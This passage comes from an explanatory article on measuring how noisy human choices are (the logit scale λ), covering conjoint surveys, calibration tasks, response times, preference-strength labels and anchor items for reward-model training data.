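At high λ, the firm earns more with gold because selling a different colour reduces price competition. At low λ, there is less price competition to avoid, so the firm earns more with silver, the more popular colour. The two colours are equally profitable at a λ of about 0.6. The text survey's own λ of 1.00 therefore favours gold, while the corrected value of 0.35 favours silver. With realistic images and incentives, the survey's own λ also favours gold, but at the corrected value of 0.61 the two colours are about equally profitable.

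The predicted price changed by $158 across the values of λ that Hauser and colleagues considered. They multiplied this by the 11.9 million Apple Watches sold in 2016 to get a revenue difference of more than $1.8 billion. This treats sales as fixed, although a higher price would normally reduce them. They found similar effects in other data. The predicted price of a digital camera fell from $275 to $195 as λ doubled from 0.6 to 1.2.

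The λ from the later task reflects more than careless choosing. If the survey estimates of someone's tastes were wrong, or the person's tastes changed in the three weeks, the model would count the resulting errors as noise. That is reasonable for forecasting sales, but it makes λ a poor measure of attentiveness. The surveys also produced different estimates of tastes. The choice of band mattered 1.88 times as much as a $150 price difference in the text survey without incentives, and 2.46 times as much in the survey with realistic images and incentives. Noise alone can't explain this change, so the differences in λ between the surveys are hard to interpret. Nobody in the later task was spending their own money, so even the corrected λ may not match a real market.

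### Calibration tasks with known values

Researchers can calculate λ if they choose the reward themselves, as in Ghosal and colleagues' robot experiments. For example, they could tell raters that each correct fact in an answer is worth two points and each spelling mistake loses one, and pay them for picking the answer with more points.

Calibration pairs could settle whether Ben chooses more noisily than Ana or has a weaker preference. In the main task, Ana picks her preferred answer 90% of the time and Ben picks the same answer 75% of the time. If both pick the better answer 90% of the time in calibration pairs with a utility gap of 1, both have a λ of 2.20, so Ben's preference in the main task is half as strong as Ana's. If Ana picks the better calibration answer 90% of the time but Ben picks it 75% of the time, his λ is half of hers and their preferences in the main task are equally strong.

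The conclusion holds only if each rater is as noisy in the main task as in calibration, and there are good reasons to doubt that. Adding up points differs from deciding which answer is more helpful. Part of the noise in the main task also comes from influences the analyst didn't record, such as a dislike of bullet points, and a task with a fully specified reward has none of these. The λ measured in calibration will then be too high for the main task, and the estimated preferences will be too weak. If Ben has more of these unrecorded influences than Ana, the comparison between them will also be wrong. In the smartwatch study, the same people's λ fell by almost two thirds between the text survey and the later task.

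The points have a known nominal value, but raters may not care about them equally. If Ben finds the bonus too small to bother with, he will choose carelessly in calibration and look noisy, even if he takes care over answers that interest him. Researchers can reduce this problem by making calibration pairs look like ordinary work and mixing the two together. They can also use two or three kinds of calibration task. If a rater's λ differs between them, it probably won't carry over to the main task either.

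Calibration also takes many comparisons. After 40 calibration pairs with a gap of 1, a 95% interval would run from about 0.4 to 1.8 for Ben's λ and from about 1.2 to 3.2 for Ana's. A test would usually fail to detect a difference between the two λs with 40 pairs each, but would detect it about three quarters of the time with 100 pairs each.

### Why slow choices suggest small differences

People usually take longer to choose between options that are close in value. Psychologists have found the same pattern in simple judgements, such as which of two numbers is larger. Many of them explain it with the drift-diffusion model, in which a person accumulates evidence about two options until it favours one of them by a set amount, the threshold h. On average, the evidence grows at a rate equal to the utility difference Δ, but it also fluctuates at random. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits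 via Human Response Time* (2024) gives the formulas for the choice probability and the average decision time:

P(a over b) = σ(2hΔ), average time = (h/Δ) × tanh(hΔ).

The first formula is a logit with a λ of 2h. A cautious person with a high threshold is therefore slower and more consistent. The second formula includes h and Δ in a different combination, so times can separate people whom choices can't. Here are Ana and three versions of Ben, with time in the model's own units:

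| | Utility difference | Threshold | Size of random fluctuations | Picks a | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1.10 | 1 | 90% | 0.88 |
| Hasty Ben | 1 | 0.55 | 1 | 75% | 0.27 |
| Lukewarm Ben | 0.5 | 1.10 | 1 | 75% | 1.10 |
| Distracted Ben | 1 | 2.20 | 2 | 75% | 1.10 |

The hasty Ben decides four times as fast as the lukewarm one, so response times can distinguish them. But an analyst using speed alone would conclude that the hasty Ben cares more than Ana, when he just needs less evidence to decide. The analyst therefore has to use both choices and response times.

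Even then, the lukewarm Ben and the distracted Ben look the same. The distracted Ben's evidence fluctuates twice as much as Ana's, and he waits for twice as much of it before choosing. This produces exactly the same choices and response times as having half Ana's preference strength and the same threshold as her. The formulas avoid this problem by setting the size of the fluctuations to 1 for everyone, so response times can separate caution from preference strength only if people's evidence is equally noisy.

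### What response times reveal without a full model

In *Time Will Tell*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021) assume much less. In their approach, each choice depends on a momentary utility difference, which varies randomly around its true average. A larger momentary difference, in either direction, leads to a faster choice. They don't assume any particular shape for the noise or formula for the response time.

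Without times, even the direction of a preference is uncertain under such weak assumptions. A person might pick x 60% of the time by small margins and y 40% of the time by large ones, so that y is better on average. But if y sometimes wins by large margins, people should pick it quickly on those occasions. The main theorem uses this to rule the possibility out. Suppose a person picks x with probability p, and let F_x(t) and F_y(t) be the shares of x choices and y choices made by time t. If

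(1 − p)F_y(t) ≤ pF_x(t) for every t,

then x has at least as high an average utility as y. In other words, wherever we stop the clock, x must have at least as many choices so far as y. For example, suppose someone picks x 70% of the time, and makes half of those choices and 60% of the y choices within two seconds. By then, x has 35% of all choices and y has 18%, so the condition holds at two seconds.

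The proof compares the two sides of the noise distribution. The share of x choices made by time t shows how often the momentary difference favours x by more than some amount, and the share of y choices shows how often it favours y by more than that amount. If x is ahead at every amount, the average difference can't favour y. The theorem gives only the direction of a preference, so it can't show whether Ana cares more than Ben.

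A second theorem lets us rank preferences by strength if the noise is symmetric. Suppose someone picks z over x 80% of the time and z over y 75%. In an ordinary logit, x would be further below z than y is. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues compare one response time from each pair, the (1 − p)/p percentile among choices of z, which is the 25th percentile for the first pair and the 33rd for the second. With symmetric noise, the momentary utility difference at that percentile is twice the true average, so a slower time means a weaker preference. If the times are 1.5 and 1.2 seconds, the preference for z over x is weaker, so x is better than y. The first pair produced more consistent choices only because it had less noise.

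The comparison assumes that response time depends on the utility difference in the same way for both pairs, so it would fail if one pair took longer to read. It would also fail between two people if one is generally slower.

### Response times in reward learning

Response times could help most with one-sided comparisons, where a rater almost always picks the same answer and the choices give little information about the size of the utility gap. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, derive the precision of estimates with and without response times. Their formulas imply that when a rater picks the better option 88% of the time, estimating the gap equally well without response times takes about 1.8 times as many comparisons. When the rater picks it 99.75% of the time, it takes about 34 times as many.

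These figures assume a known threshold that is the same for every comparison. Sawarni and colleagues confirmed the advantage in experiments on image preferences, but they simulated the choices and response times with the same diffusion model, so the experiments don't show whether real response times follow that model.

Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, allow raters to have different tastes. They prove that choices and response times can together recover the average utility difference in a population, even if every rater is anonymous and makes only one choice. On real choices between payments at different dates, their method did as well as one given the threshold in advance. The error of a method that used only choices stopped falling as the data grew.

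They estimate the threshold from the data, mainly from the fastest responses, but assume that everyone shares it, which, as they point out, gives everyone the same temperature. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026), which uses response times to adapt a reward model to new raters, also fixes one threshold for everyone. These methods therefore account for differences in taste but not for the differences in consistency that make pooling risky.

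Results on real chatbot annotations are less encouraging. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) compares response times only within each rater, so it doesn't have to assume that raters share a threshold. It sorts each rater's comparisons from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to give the faster ones larger gaps. In simulations, this matched an ordinary Bradley–Terry model while using 61–83% as much data. On the MultiPref annotations, response times were not a useful signal. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest this is because the raters also had to explain their choices and answer other questions, which lengthened the recorded times.

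To collect usable response times, a project should start timing when the answers appear, stop when the rater chooses, and ask any other questions afterwards. It should also record the length of the answers, since reading a long one can take far longer than deciding. Distraction is harder to deal with. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* warns that times from crowdsourced workers may be unreliable because their attention varies, and suggests eye-tracking as a check.

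### Asking how strong a preference is

The most direct approach is to let raters say that an answer is "slightly better" or "much better". These labels contain information about how reliable a choice is. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared chatbot answers written with and without access to personal information about them. Three days later, ten participants repeated a total of 75 comparisons. They preferred the same answer in 34 of the 46 comparisons (73.9%) they had first labelled "much better", and in 17 of the 29 (58.6%) they had labelled "slightly better". With so few comparisons, a gap this large could easily arise by chance (p ≈ 0.17).

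Like other ordered answers, strength labels can fix the scale if everyone uses the same cutoffs. Suppose raters say "much better" whenever the difference in utility, including noise, exceeds a cutoff c. The log-odds of picking a are λΔ and the log-odds of calling it much better are λ(Δ − c). Subtracting the second from the first leaves λc, so if c is the same for everyone, the analyst can compare raters' λs.

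| | Utility difference | λ | Cutoff | Picks a | Says a is much better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy Ben | 1 | 1.10 | 0.5 | 75% | 63% |
| Lukewarm Ben | 0.5 | 2.20 | 0.5 | 75% | 50% |
| Noisy Ben, reluctant to say "much" | 1 | 1.10 | 1 | 75% | 50% |

If both Bens use the same cutoff for "much better", the noisy Ben says it more often than the lukewarm one. But if the noisy Ben reserves the phrase for larger differences, his answers can match the lukewarm Ben's exactly, and collecting more labels of the same kind won't distinguish the two. Giving all raters the same worked examples of "slightly better" and "much better" before they start should bring their cutoffs closer together, but can't guarantee that they match.

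Researchers should ask about confidence separately from strength of preference. Someone offered $10.01 or $10.00 is certain which is better but hardly cares which they get, while someone choosing between two job offers may care a great deal and be very unsure which is better.

Strength labels have so far done little for reward models. On MultiPref, where raters marked each preference as slight or clear, Kaufmann and colleagues used these labels in place of response times. This raised the score on a separate benchmark by 0.6 percentage points, which was not significant. Using agreement among the four people who judged each pair instead raised it by 3.0 points. But agreement depends on noise and shared tastes as well as strength, so it doesn't fix the scale either.

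Keeping only the strong preferences is also risky. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* did this because the others were inconsistent, which left 291 of 821 judgements. Raters who often say "much better" will contribute more of the remaining data than raters who rarely say it, and the comparisons that show which answers are close will be lost.

### Anchor items, random assignment and rater identifiers

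Anchor items are comparisons that every pool of raters makes. If the pools value the anchors equally, the ratio of their log-odds is their relative scale, as it was for Ana and Ben. If one pool picks the better answer in an anchor pair 90% of the time and another picks it 75% of the time, the second pool's estimated scale is 0.5 times the first's. With 100 independent judgements from each pool, the 95% interval for this ratio runs from about 0.30 to 0.83, and with 400 it runs from 0.39 to 0.64, so a handful of anchor judgements is not enough to correct for a difference in scale.

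The best anchors are pairs on which the pools have little reason to disagree, such as a correct answer and one with a moderately obvious mistake. The mistake should not be too obvious, because a pair that nearly everyone gets right provides little information about λ. A project should use several anchors with gaps of different sizes to test whether one factor explains all the differences between the pools. It should also spread them through the work, since raters may become less careful as they tire. Anchors share the main weakness of calibration tasks, because a pool that is consistent about factual mistakes may be less consistent about tone.

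Assigning items to raters at random gives every item the same mix of raters, apart from chance differences. This prevents the reversed rankings that pooling can otherwise cause. When items need expertise, as medical answers do, the project can randomise among qualified raters and send some items to more than one pool of raters.

Researchers can also assign raters at random to different working conditions. Suppose a company wants to know whether a new annotation screen makes raters less consistent. If it compares two existing teams, the one with smaller coefficients might be noisier or might care less. Assigning raters to screens at random should give the two groups similar preferences to begin with. A proportional fall in every coefficient then points to noise, unless the new screen also changes how much raters care, for example by making the answers tedious to read.

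None of this is much use unless the dataset records who made each choice. A random code for each rater is enough, so the dataset doesn't need names. With these codes, an analyst can compare fast and slow choices by the same person, check each rater's answers to repeated items, estimate a λ for each rater, and avoid treating 100 choices by one person as choices by 100 people. The project should also store the time of each choice, its place in the session and which answer appeared on the left, because it can't reconstruct any of these later.
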